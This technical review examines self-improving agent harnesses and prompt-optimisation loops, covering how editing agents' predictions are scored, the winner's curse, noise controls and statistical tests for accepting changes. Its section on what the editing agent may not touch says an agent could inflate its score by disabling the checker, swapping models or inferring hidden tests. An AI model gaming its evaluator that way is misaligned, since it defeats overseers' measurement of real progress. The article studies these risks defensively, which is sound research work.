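In the first round, for example, the coding agent often checked its work with a shortcut, such as counting the rows in a file instead of checking their values. The editing agent responded by adding 68 lines to the prompt, including a rule to reproduce the official check before finishing. It listed 14 tasks that this change should fix.

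Such an entry is a predictive review written by the change's author. It is easier to check than most performance claims in pull requests because it names individual tasks that the loop will run anyway.

### Matching predictions to results

Suppose the editing agent makes two changes, A and B. It predicts that A will fix five tasks and B will fix four others, nine in total. In the next round, six tasks improve, including three of the nine. Precision is the share of predicted fixes that happened, here 3/9 or 33%. Recall is the share of actual fixes that the agent predicted, here 3/6 or 50%. The same measures apply to predicted regressions.

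If all three matches were on A's list, B has no confirmed fix and the loop may roll it back. But B could have caused the three improvements that nobody predicted. The 68-line prompt change also helped with a task that wasn't on its list, recovering a damaged database. The coding agent had succeeded in one of two attempts before the change, and it succeeded in both in every round afterwards.

The editing agent can also predict the same fixes for two different changes. The coding agent sometimes produced a correct result and then deleted it while tidying up. The editing agent added a prompt rule against this and a guard in the shell tool that blocked such deletions, and it listed the same four tasks for both changes. On one of them, an image-rendering task, the coding agent went from failing both attempts to passing both. The manifest cannot show which change caused the improvement, but the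 logs show that in both successful attempts the agent still tried to delete the image and the guard stopped it, so the prompt rule alone had not been enough.

The paper describes a loop that rolls back a change if its predicted fixes do not appear, but doesn't specify how many must appear. If one is enough, a change with a long list of predicted fixes will usually survive by chance. For example, if each of 14 listed tasks has an independent 15% chance of improving without the change, at least one will improve about 90% of the time.

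The editing agent also uses some judgement in deciding what to roll back. It is instructed to keep changes that work, refine promising ones, and replace failed ones with a fix in a different part of the harness. After the score fell from 75.8% to 73.0% by the seventh round, the agent kept the deletion guard and a recent set of automatic warnings, and repaired weaknesses in both. The score then rose to 77.0%, the highest of the run.

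Undoing a change does not always restore a version the loop has tested. If the loop removes B but keeps A, and the agent then adds C, the next round tests A and C together for the first time. Any problem that arises because A relied on B will look like a fault in C.

### What the editing agent may not touch

The editing agent can edit only the harness files. It can read the logs but cannot change them, the software that records them, the program that checks the answers, or the model's settings. It is also not allowed to delete the original prompt. Without these limits, it could raise the score by disabling the checker, switching to another model, or giving the model more time to reason. Shah and Kathrotia recommend the same separation for self-improving harnesses in general, with grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox.

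Some of the limits are harder to enforce. The prompt forbids the agent from writing solutions for particular tasks or trying to work out the hidden tests from the logs. File permissions cannot detect either, so somebody has to read the changes to check whether the agent obeyed.

### How accurate the predictions were

The paper compares the editing agent's predictions with random ones over nine rounds:

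| Prediction | Precision | Random precision | Recall | Random recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that will improve | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks that will get worse | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the loop's attribution of its own results is "reliable for fixes but blind to regressions", but "reliable" is too strong. About two-thirds of the predicted fixes did not happen, and the agent failed to predict almost half of the fixes that did. Accuracy ranged from close to zero in some rounds to nearly perfect in others.

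The random baseline makes the fix predictions look better than they are, because it draws from all 89 tasks. A task that already passes cannot be fixed, and the editing agent knows which tasks failed. At a pass rate of 73%, 48 of the 178 attempts (two per task) fail, so between 24 and 48 tasks have room to improve. The 6.5% baseline implies that about 5.8 tasks improved per round. Random guessing among the tasks with a failed attempt would be right 12% to 24% of the time. The agent's 33.7% is 1.4 to 2.8 times that rate, compared with about 5 times the original baseline.

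The agent's regression predictions were of little practical use. It named 43 tasks as being at risk, and 5 of them got worse. A developer who retested only those 43 tasks would have missed 40 of the 45 regressions.

Some of the apparent fixes and regressions were probably chance. If the agent solves a task half the time and gets two attempts per round, the task's result will improve from one round to the next 31% of the time and get worse 31% of the time, even if nobody changes the harness. No reviewer can predict these changes by reading an edit, so even an excellent reviewer would score well below 100%. The paper reports no repeated runs of an unchanged harness, which would show how many tasks change on their own.

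One response to poor foresight is to train the editor on the results of its changes. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate editing model with 9 billion parameters. Their system installs each proposed change separately, reruns a batch of tasks, and rewards the editor with the average change in the results. The batch includes tasks that the agent had already solved, so breaking them lowers the reward. The trained editor raised an agent's average success on three benchmarks from 44.3% to 53.6%. When the researchers instead prompted leading general-purpose models to edit the harness, the gains were unstable or limited, and some of these models made the agent worse at a simulated shopping task. The training does not teach the editor to predict which tasks an edit will break.

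### How much the harness improved

*Agentic Harness Engineering* raised the share of successful attempts on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, or 13 more successes in 178 attempts. Codex, a human-designed harness, scored 71.9%. The researchers ran only one campaign of ten rounds. They picked the best round by its score on the same 89 tasks that had guided the changes, so the 77.0% is probably too high.

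They also tested the finished harness, without further changes, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 75.6% of them, compared with 75.2% for the starting harness, a difference of about two tasks. The clearest benefit on these new tasks was that it used 12% fewer tokens. Two competing methods that change what the model reads in its prompt did slightly worse than the starting harness and used more tokens.

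The harness also raised the Terminal-Bench 2 scores of models that were not used to develop it: DeepSeek by 10.1 percentage points, Qwen by 6.3 and Gemini by 5.1. These gains suggest that the changes are not specific to GPT-5.4, but the tests used the original 89 tasks, so they cannot show whether the changes help with other tasks.

### Which change deserves the credit

To separate the effects of the harness's main components, Lin and colleagues added each finished component alone to the starting harness:

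| Harness | Success on all tasks | Success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With the new prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| With all four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

On their own, the memory, tools and middleware gained 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, or 11.1 in total, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On hard tasks, the memory alone did much better than the complete harness. The researchers attribute this to several components making the agent check its work before finishing, which uses up its limited time on repeated checks.

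The prompt lowered the score when added alone, even though the manifest linked its early rules to fixed tasks. The rules may be useful only with the new tools and middleware. The small differences may also be noise, since 2.3 points is only four attempts. Either way, a component's contribution depends on what else is in the harness, so a change that helped in round two may be useless or harmful by round ten.

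*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes results more directly, by testing each change separately before installing it. A model groups its own failures by cause and proposes several small changes to its harness. It attaches to each change an audit record of the failure it targets, the part of the harness it edits, the expected effect and the risk of regressions. The system then builds one version of the harness per change and runs each version on two sets of tasks. The model has seen logs from only one of the two sets.

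A change passes if the number of successes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. A change that gains three successes on the first set but loses one on the second fails, despite the net gain. Each new version differs from the current one by a single change, so any difference in score comes from that change or from chance. Testing changes before installing them also makes a harmful change less likely to enter the harness, whereas *Agentic Harness Engineering* installs every change and tests it afterwards.

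This protection requires more testing. With four proposals, Self-Harness has to test five versions of the harness per round, including the incumbent, while *Agentic Harness Engineering* tests one. But the rule counts only total successes, so a change that fixes five tasks and breaks four others in the same set can still pass. The expected effects and risks in the audit record do not affect the decision. If several changes pass, the system merges them and continues from the result without first checking that the combination is better than the incumbent. That check matters because, as the component results above show, changes that each help alone can interfere with one another.

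Self-Harness improved all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 3.5 to 40.6 points overall. On the tasks with unseen logs, the smallest gain was from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts. The paper calls these tasks held-out, but they are a selection set because the acceptance rule uses their scores.

Another check is whether the changed code ran at all. HarnessBank, one of the systems that Shah and Kathrotia describe, keeps a change only if the logs show that its new code ran and the results improved. Code that never ran cannot have caused a gain, so this check can rule out some false credit with little effort.

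### Whether changes repair the failures that prompted them

An agent can score higher after a change prompted by one of its failures even if the model proposing the change did not understand the failure. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) uses the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether such gains are evidence of understanding.

The test works because the Darwin Gödel Machine usually picks at random which failed task to diagnose. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks, and a changed version of it solves 2 of them. If seeing the diagnosed task had no influence on the change, that task was as likely to be solved as any of the other 19, so its chance was 2/20, or 10%. Adding up these chances over many changes gives the number of diagnosed tasks that should be solved if the choice of task made no difference.

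This method doesn't require estimating how difficult the tasks are. A hard task is less likely to be repaired, but the random draw makes it equally likely to be the task shown or one of those used for comparison. The quality of each change doesn't matter either, because the method always compares failures of the same agent.

The logs contain 145 usable changes from six runs on two benchmarks. Twelve changes repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for failures that prompted a change and 11.6% for the agents' other failures. The 95% interval for the difference is −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so the logs provide no evidence that diagnosing a failure made its repair more likely. The test would probably have detected a large benefit, since it had about an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point increase in the repair rate.

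The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine may explain part of this result. Its proposals are meant to be general, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. In one run, three different failures from two software projects each led to a proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines without rewriting the whole file. But even a general improvement should help with the failure that inspired it more often than with an unrelated one, unless all the failures have the same cause, in which case a change that removes the cause will help them all equally. The result therefore doesn't show that the changes were useless.

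The changes broke almost as many tasks as they repaired. Of the 58 SWE-bench tasks on which both versions were tested, a typical change repaired about 7 and broke about 6. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, roughly 5.8 tasks improved and 5 got worse in each round. In both systems, a score shows only the small net gain, not how many tasks improved or got worse.

### How selection alone can raise the score

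The Darwin Gödel Machine's best score on SWE-bench still rose from 20% to 50%. He's explanation is that selection could have produced this rise even if the changes had no effect on average. Suppose that half of all changes raise an agent's true ability by six points and the other half lower it by six. The average effect is zero, but a system that mostly builds on its best agents will keep most of the increases and abandon most of the decreases, so its agents really do improve even though no diagnosis guided the improvement.

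A simulation supports this explanation. It chose parents and kept agents by the same rules as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its changes had an average effect of zero. Their effects varied as much as those of the real changes, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The median best score was 51%, and 90% of runs ended between 37% and 65%, so the real system's 50% is typical of the simulated runs. The version of the system where every working agent replaces its parent does not select by score. Its best score was 23%, close to the 24% in the simulation of that version.

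The simulation's settings come from the same runs it is meant to reproduce. It shows that selection would have been sufficient, but not that diagnosis contributed nothing. Another comparison in the logs also suggests that diagnosis added little. Changes based on general goals written by the system's designers, such as avoiding empty answers, raised the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for changes based on a diagnosed task.

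According to the logs, 55% of self-editing attempts in the second half of the SWE-bench run produced a working agent, compared with 23% of attempts in a separate run where the original agent did all the editing. Self-editing may therefore have helped by producing more working agents to select from.

### When feedback does direct the repair

Under more favourable conditions, models can use a failure to guide a repair. In a controlled experiment by He, a small model, Qwen3-4B, received a short set of instructions for answering 180 reasoning questions. It then rewrote the instructions after seeing one randomly chosen question it had answered wrongly, along with its response and the correct answer.

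This time the feedback had a clear effect. In 14 of 27 cases, the new instructions corrected the answer to the question shown, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But they lowered the overall score by 19 points on average. A typical revision corrected about 10 wrong answers and broke about 44 correct ones. More than half of the broken answers failed because of their form, such as when the model ran out of space before answering. Many revisions had rewritten the line that controlled the length and format of the answers.

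The revisions helped more when the original instructions contained planted errors, such as a rule to round every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. They raised the score by 5.4 points on average in that case, because removing one bad rule can fix many answers. A change can thus fix its target and still do harm overall, and it is more likely to help if many failures share a cause that the model can edit.

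The experiment also shows that the cause recorded for a failure can be wrong. One planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" where the checker expected "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, the diagnosis was that the model had not followed the rule, although it had. None of the 12 revisions stopped the rule from causing failures, and two of them made its wording firmer. With a manifest, the next round would expose this kind of mistake, because the predicted fixes would not appear.

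A second study compared different feedback for the same wrong answer. Qwen3-4B repaired the answer 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. An agent that answered questions by writing short programs did just as well after seeing a similar failure as after seeing the one it had to repair, because failures of the same type shared a cause.

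The second study kept the rules on answer length and format outside the text that the model could edit. Qwen3-4B's revisions then turned 5% to 7% of correct answers on new questions into wrong ones, compared with 31% in the first experiment. The studies differ in other ways too, but the result supports preventing an editing model from changing the answer format.

Longer loops followed the same pattern. After eight rounds, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on new questions had risen by 13 to 15 points when the original instructions contained the planted rounding rule, and had barely changed when they did not. Results were similar whether the instructions were rewritten in full, edited one part at a time, or revised with GEPA, an established prompt optimiser. The tests used small models and artificial errors, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems.

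### What a prediction record adds to the score

Suppose two changes each raise the score by one task. The first fixes three of the four tasks its author predicted it would fix, but breaks two others. The second fixes none of its four predicted tasks but fixes one other. Checking the predictions gives a reason to handle the two changes differently. The first seems to work as intended, so the next step is to find out why it broke two tasks. The second may have helped by luck or for an unknown reason, so it needs another test before later changes build on it.

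The record also shows how far to trust the editing agent's predictions. After nine rounds in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the manifest showed that the agent's warnings about regressions were almost worthless. A developer who knows this will rerun every task after a change, including those the agent considers safe. Scores alone could not have revealed the problem, because they don't include what the agent expected.

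These benefits depend on measurement. Most regressions were absent from the manifest's predictions and showed up only because the loop reran all 89 tasks. The score can also fall even when the predictions are accurate. In the controlled experiment, revisions fixed the answers they targeted but broke many others.

To separate these effects, He recommends recording three results for each change: whether it repaired the failure that prompted it, how many of the agent's other failures it repaired, and how many correct answers it broke. If the system also picks the failure at random, anyone can later test whether the feedback made a difference. This takes little extra work in a loop that already runs the tasks, but it requires keeping the result of each task as well as the total. The Darwin Gödel Machine's published logs made such a test possible because they included each proposal, the failure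 behind it and the result of each task.

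## Why measured gains overstate real ones

A loop that measures every change can still report more progress than it has made. Suppose it tests four versions of an agent on 64 tasks, and each version would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run. Chance alone might give them scores of 55%, 58%, 61% and 66%. The loop keeps the version that scored 66%, but that version will still solve only about 60% of new tasks. The best of several noisy scores is, on average, too high, an effect called the winner's curse.

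Animal breeders, decision analysts and companies that run online experiments have studied versions of this problem. In the preprint *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) estimated the problem's size in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions.

### How much of a gain is luck

Hu and Tang measure both inflation and overstatement. Inflation is a system version's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on held-out items. Overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out items, which equals the rise in inflation between the two versions. Suppose the starting version scores 50% on the selection set and 52% on held-out items, while the final version scores 70% and 60%. Inflation rises from −2 points to 10. The measured gain is 20 points and the real gain is 8, so the overstatement is 12 points.

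In each round of their model, the loop tests K candidates and the incumbent on the same n items. True effects and measurement errors follow normal distributions. The best-scoring candidate's gain over the incumbent is then too high by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

with σ² = s² + v/n and h² = s²/σ². The symbols mean the following:

- s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, so it measures how much they really differ.
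- v is the noise per item, defined as half the variance of the difference between two candidates' results. If two equally good candidates get different results on one item in ten, v is 0.05.
- σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains within a round, which combines real differences and noise.
- h² is the share of that variation that is real.
- κ is the expected value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.
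- E[c] is the average of the error that all candidates share because the loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same items. It is zero if the items are fresh.

If four candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent and are tested on 64 fresh items with a v of 0.05, then s and h² are both zero and σ is √(0.05/64), or 0.028. The best candidate will appear to beat the incumbent by an average of 0.028 × 1.03, or about 2.9 points, through luck alone. The apparent gain would be 4.9 points with 16 candidates and 64 items, or 5.8 points with four candidates and 16 items.

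When candidates truly differ, more of the winner's measured lead is real. If their true effects had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer of the four would lead the average candidate by about 4.2 points on the 64 items, and a little over half of that lead would be real.

### When most proposals do harm

The formula describes the best candidate before the loop decides whether to accept it. The acceptance step then filters candidates a second time, and its effect depends on how many proposals are harmful.

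Hu and Tang ran loops in which Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for three tasks. In TREC, the model classifies a question as one of 50 types. In Banking77, it classifies a bank customer's message as one of 77 topics. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model was given four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions, and the loop adopted the best of these if it scored higher than the current one. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate instruction on 600 held-out items.

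First-round rewrites often helped. On TREC, 75% to 100% of them were better than the starting sentence. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current sentence, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger models were little better at proposing rewrites, and 7% to 20% of their later ones helped.

A harmful change is accepted only when test error makes it look helpful, so the measured gains from accepted changes overstate the real ones even if the loop tests one candidate at a time. If a change lowers accuracy by 3 points and the test error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the change will appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop will record an average gain of 1.6 points, although accuracy has fallen by 3.

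If every proposal were like this and the loop tested one per round on fresh items, accuracy would fall by about half a point per round, or nearly 10 points after 20 rounds, while the log would contain only gains. Testing more candidates per round speeds up the decline because each one is another chance of a lucky score, while using more test items slows it.

Hu and Tang found this effect in single decisions. They replayed decisions from earlier runs with a fresh set of 16 items each time. The loop accepted a change in 44% of the decisions, 58% of the accepted changes were harmful, and the average decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points.

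The evidence from complete runs, which reused their items, is weaker. In three early runs on Banking77 with 16 items, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 5.4 points on average. Eight later runs did not reproduce the loss. Their selection score rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, a drop that chance could explain.

### Reusing the same test items

Most loops test every round on the same items, so a lucky score remains the one to beat in later rounds. Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 60% but scored 70% on the selection set. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 63% has to beat 70% to be accepted. The inflated score keeps out modest improvements as well as harmful changes. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. The rewrite can pass more easily if it shares the incumbent's luck, for example because it keeps a sentence that happens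 to suit these items.

Their measurements fit this account. With 16 items, measured gains from changes accepted in the first round exceeded the real gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the model predicts. Changes accepted later were compared with an incumbent already chosen on the same items, and their measured gains were 5.2 points too high. The excess would have been 9.7 points if the items had been fresh.

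Each later overstatement is smaller but adds to the earlier ones. The table shows the current instruction's average inflation, in points, relative to the starting instruction's.

| Selection items | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

It is less clear whether lock-in makes a loop reject real improvements. In the second half of the runs where the researchers scored every candidate, 1.7% of candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set, while 16% beat it on held-out items. But most of that 16% were ahead by less than 1.8 points, which is within the error of the held-out test.

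Drawing new items every round removes the hurdle, but it didn't help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Over three runs with 64 items on TREC, loops with fresh items accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points, while loops that reused items accepted 16 changes and gained 21.3. The comparison is small, and the loops with fresh items had fewer valid candidates. Still, a loop whose proposals are mostly harmful may benefit from a test that is hard to pass.

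*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and of Kaggle competitions in which reusing test data caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. This is reassuring for large test sets. ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images, but a self-improving agent is often tested on only a few dozen tasks.

### Reported and real gains

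Hu and Tang pre-registered their main experiment, fixing its design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. They used a new set of 600 held-out items and eight runs per condition. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the measurement. The table gives average results after 20 rounds, in points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
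|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 items in the selection set, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant everywhere except on Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On TREC, the larger selection set also led to better instructions, though it required 16 times as much testing. It made no clear difference to the real gain on the other two tasks. None of the stricter acceptance rules the researchers tried beat the simple one over whole runs.

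A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve on, so Hu and Tang also ran the loop from a competent instruction that Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, had written in an earlier run. They also tested two established prompt optimisers. GEPA rewrites an instruction after studying failures, uses the same validation items to score every candidate it keeps, and returns the one with the highest score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions and searches it using the same kind of score. For both optimisers, Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions and a larger model wrote the instructions.

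| System and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent instruction, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent instruction, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
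| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, every system's reported gain was much larger than its actual gain, by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. The loop's figures are exploratory, because Hu and Tang added half of the runs after seeing the results of the first half. The GEPA figures don't cast doubt on the gains in the GEPA paper, which were measured on separate test sets.

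Using more validation items made GEPA's reported scores more accurate but did not improve its instructions. Each version had 2,250 test calls, so GEPA could collect 91 candidate programs with 16 items per test, but only 9 with 256. A small validation set can therefore be a sensible choice for searching even if its scores are useless for measuring progress.

Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was up to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. The formula assumes that candidates are independent draws, but GEPA builds its pool from candidates that have already done well on the same validation set.

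### Scoring the procedure instead of the winner

An optimiser's winning score can answer two different questions: how well the chosen version did on the items that chose it, or how well the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying will do on new tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, designed a method called SIREN for estimates closer to the second. It works as follows:

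1. Finish tuning and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of items that the tuner never used and split it in half at random.
3. Use the scores on one half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for higher scores.
4. Score the candidates on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

The method also produces a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the items, which is cheap because nobody has to run the tuner again.

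The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with 11 open models, two tuning methods and four budgets. Reporting the best candidate's score gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

Such small differences can reverse a decision about whether to deploy a tuned model. On mathematics, the untuned Yi-1.5 model scored 19.6%. With one of the budgets, the best tuned candidate scored higher, at 21.4%, but the reference value for tuning was 19.3%, below the untuned score. Judging whether tuning had helped by the best candidate's score gave the right answer in 109 of all 176 comparisons, while using SIREN gave the right answer in 167.

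This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting. With the experiments' settings, a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another receives only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A developer who deploys the best candidate may do better than that average. Part of the gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points is therefore a real advantage of the winner, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules.

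### Apparent gains in a model that never trained

Noise can also produce apparent gains where there are no competing candidates. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of self-training and tracked which mathematics problems it learned to solve and which it stopped being able to solve. As a control, they ran the same evaluation on a frozen copy of the model, so any change in that copy's results had to be measurement error.

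The researchers tested the frozen copy twice on the same 200 problems, taking one answer to each, and it appeared to have learned six problems and lost nine. They had set the model to always choose its most likely words, which should give the same answers both times. The answers differed mainly because the server processes requests in batches, which slightly alters the calculations. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Asking each question 128 times and comparing success rates left one lost problem and none learned.

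A common test for new abilities did worse. It counts a problem as newly within reach if the original model never solved it in a fixed number of attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. With 128 attempts, the frozen copy solved 7 of the 25 competition problems it had failed before, which the test counted as gains. The test includes only problems with no successes in the first measurement, and some of those failures were due to chance.

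All seven problems had exactly one success in 128 attempts, so requiring two successes eliminated the false gains in that comparison. But Xu and colleagues had 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, one from the start of each experiment, which gave 110 comparisons of the model with itself. Under the stricter rule, the false gains still averaged 5.8% across these comparisons. The rule had looked perfect because the researchers chose it to fit one sample of noise, which is why controls need repeating just as scores do.

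Their replacement pools all 11 evaluations, for 1,408 attempts per problem, and tests statistically whether the trained model solves each problem more often than the original model. By this test, training on answers from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while three forms of self-training improved results on none, one or two.

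The losses from self-training were larger than noise could explain. Of 1,163 problems chosen to be near the limit of the model's ability, 88 to 106 went from solved to unsolved, compared with about 8 from noise alone. A noise control like this can confirm real changes as well as expose false ones.

Xu and colleagues also found errors that were not due to chance. In one, a fixed limit on answer length made the most effective training method look like the most destructive one. The remedy was to record how many answers the limit cut off.

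### Testing the first and latest versions on unused items

Hu and Tang recommend checking a loop's reported gain by scoring the starting and current versions on items the loop has never used for selection, then taking the difference. With 64 such items, the check needs 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop uses to test candidates over 20 rounds with 16 selection items.

In a test on 151 runs with 16 selection items, the real gain averaged 6.2 points. The gains the loops reported were too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. A check on 64 items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points, which is still almost as large as the average gain. A single check of this size therefore often cannot distinguish a loop that works from one that has achieved nothing. Doubling the number of items reduces the error only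 to 4.4 points, and reliably detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

The check is most useful when the selection set is small. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for a check on 64 unused items, although the report was still 1.8 points too high on average. The 64 items must also play no part in selection. If a developer runs the check after every round and keeps the version that scores best, those items become a selection set and the winner's curse applies to them too.

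Correcting the reported gain without extra tests works less well. Hu and Tang used the loop's records to estimate how much of each accepted candidate's lead was noise, then reduced the reported gain by that amount. The average bias nearly disappeared, but the typical error was 10.7 points because the correction removed too much on some tasks and too little on others. All of these figures come from short instructions and tasks with a definite right answer. Agents that work over many steps add more randomness, which could make the winner's curse larger.

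Published studies often lack such checks. Hu and Tang cite an audit by Arce (2026) that found that controls were commonly omitted in 41 papers on self-improving agents. According to its title, most of these papers fail two or more "evaluation traps". Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. By their count, 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selection. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice more and tested those results, which is needed to show that a gain was not one lucky run. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the shares were 45% and 14%.

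## Statistical tests for accepting a change

A loop that keeps every change with a higher score will keep some that scored higher only by luck. A stricter rule uses a statistical test and accepts a change only if a gain that large would be unlikely by chance. Such tests are standard for a single decision, but a loop may make hundreds, and each proposal depends on the results of earlier ones. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a worthless change, testing 100 such changes would lead to five false acceptances on average.

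### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine had to prove that a change was useful before making it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with statistical evidence that the new version scores better. They also limit the chance that the system ever makes a false acceptance. In the 2026 revision of their design, each change goes through five steps:

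1. Propose. Any method may generate candidates, and a quick screening test can remove weak ones.
2. Freeze. The system fixes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing results.
3. Reserve. It sets aside part of a total error budget for this attempt.
4. Test. It scores both versions on the same freshly drawn items and records the difference on each.
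5. Decide. It adopts the candidate only if the test passes. The reserved part of the budget is gone either way.

Suppose the total budget δ is 0.05. One way to divide it is to give attempt k the share α_k = 0.05/[k(k+1)], which is 0.025 for the first attempt, 0.0083 for the second and 0.0042 for the third. The first k shares add up to 0.05 × k/(k+1), so the total never exceeds 0.05 however long the loop runs.

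The theorem has two conditions. Whatever happened earlier, the test at attempt k must adopt a candidate that is no better than the incumbent with a probability of at most α_k. The shares α_k must also add up to no more than δ. Then

P(at least one false acceptance, ever) ≤ δ

The probability of a false acceptance at attempt k is at most α_k. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of at least one false acceptance is at most α_1 + α_2 + …, which is at most δ. This argument doesn't require the attempts to be independent, which matters because each candidate builds on earlier decisions.

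With a budget of 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every adopted change is a real improvement and that the system's true score never falls. But a system that rejected every proposal would also satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't guarantee progress.

### A test that can stop at any time

An ordinary significance test requires the number of items to be fixed in advance. Someone who checks the result after every item, and stops as soon as it looks good, will falsely accept changes far more often than the stated error rate. Wu and colleagues describe a test that avoids this problem and works like a series of bets.

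An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly stakes a fraction λ of it on the candidate beating the incumbent on the next item. If X is the candidate's score on an item minus the incumbent's, the wealth after n items is

E = (1 + λX₁) × (1 + λX₂) × … × (1 + λXₙ)

The candidate passes as soon as E reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 0.05. With λ = 0.5, an item that only the candidate solves multiplies E by 1.5, and an item that only the incumbent solves halves it. Items that both or neither solve leave E unchanged. Eight wins in a row raise E from 1 to 25.6, so the candidate passes. If it starts with three losses, it needs 13 wins to pass.

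If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the bettor's average wealth cannot rise above 1 under any stopping rule. If more than one in 20 such bettors reached a wealth of 20 and stopped there, the average would exceed 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. This result is known as Ville's inequality, and it lets the tester check the wealth after every item.

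The size of the bet affects which improvements the test can detect. With λ = 0.5, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the items on which the two versions differ. Suppose the candidate alone solves 6% of the items and the incumbent alone solves 4%. The candidate is two percentage points better but wins only 60% of the differing items, so it would pass less than half the time, however many items the tester used. With a smaller bet, the test can detect such a gain but takes longer to confirm a large one. Wu and colleagues' version averages the wealth from several bet sizes chosen in advance.

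### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem depends on conditions that the surrounding software has to enforce:

- The system cannot rewrite its evaluator. The scoring code, the test, the access to test data and the record of the error budget must all be out of its reach.
- The goal stays fixed. The guarantee covers one scoring rule and one distribution of tasks, and says nothing about what happens if either changes.
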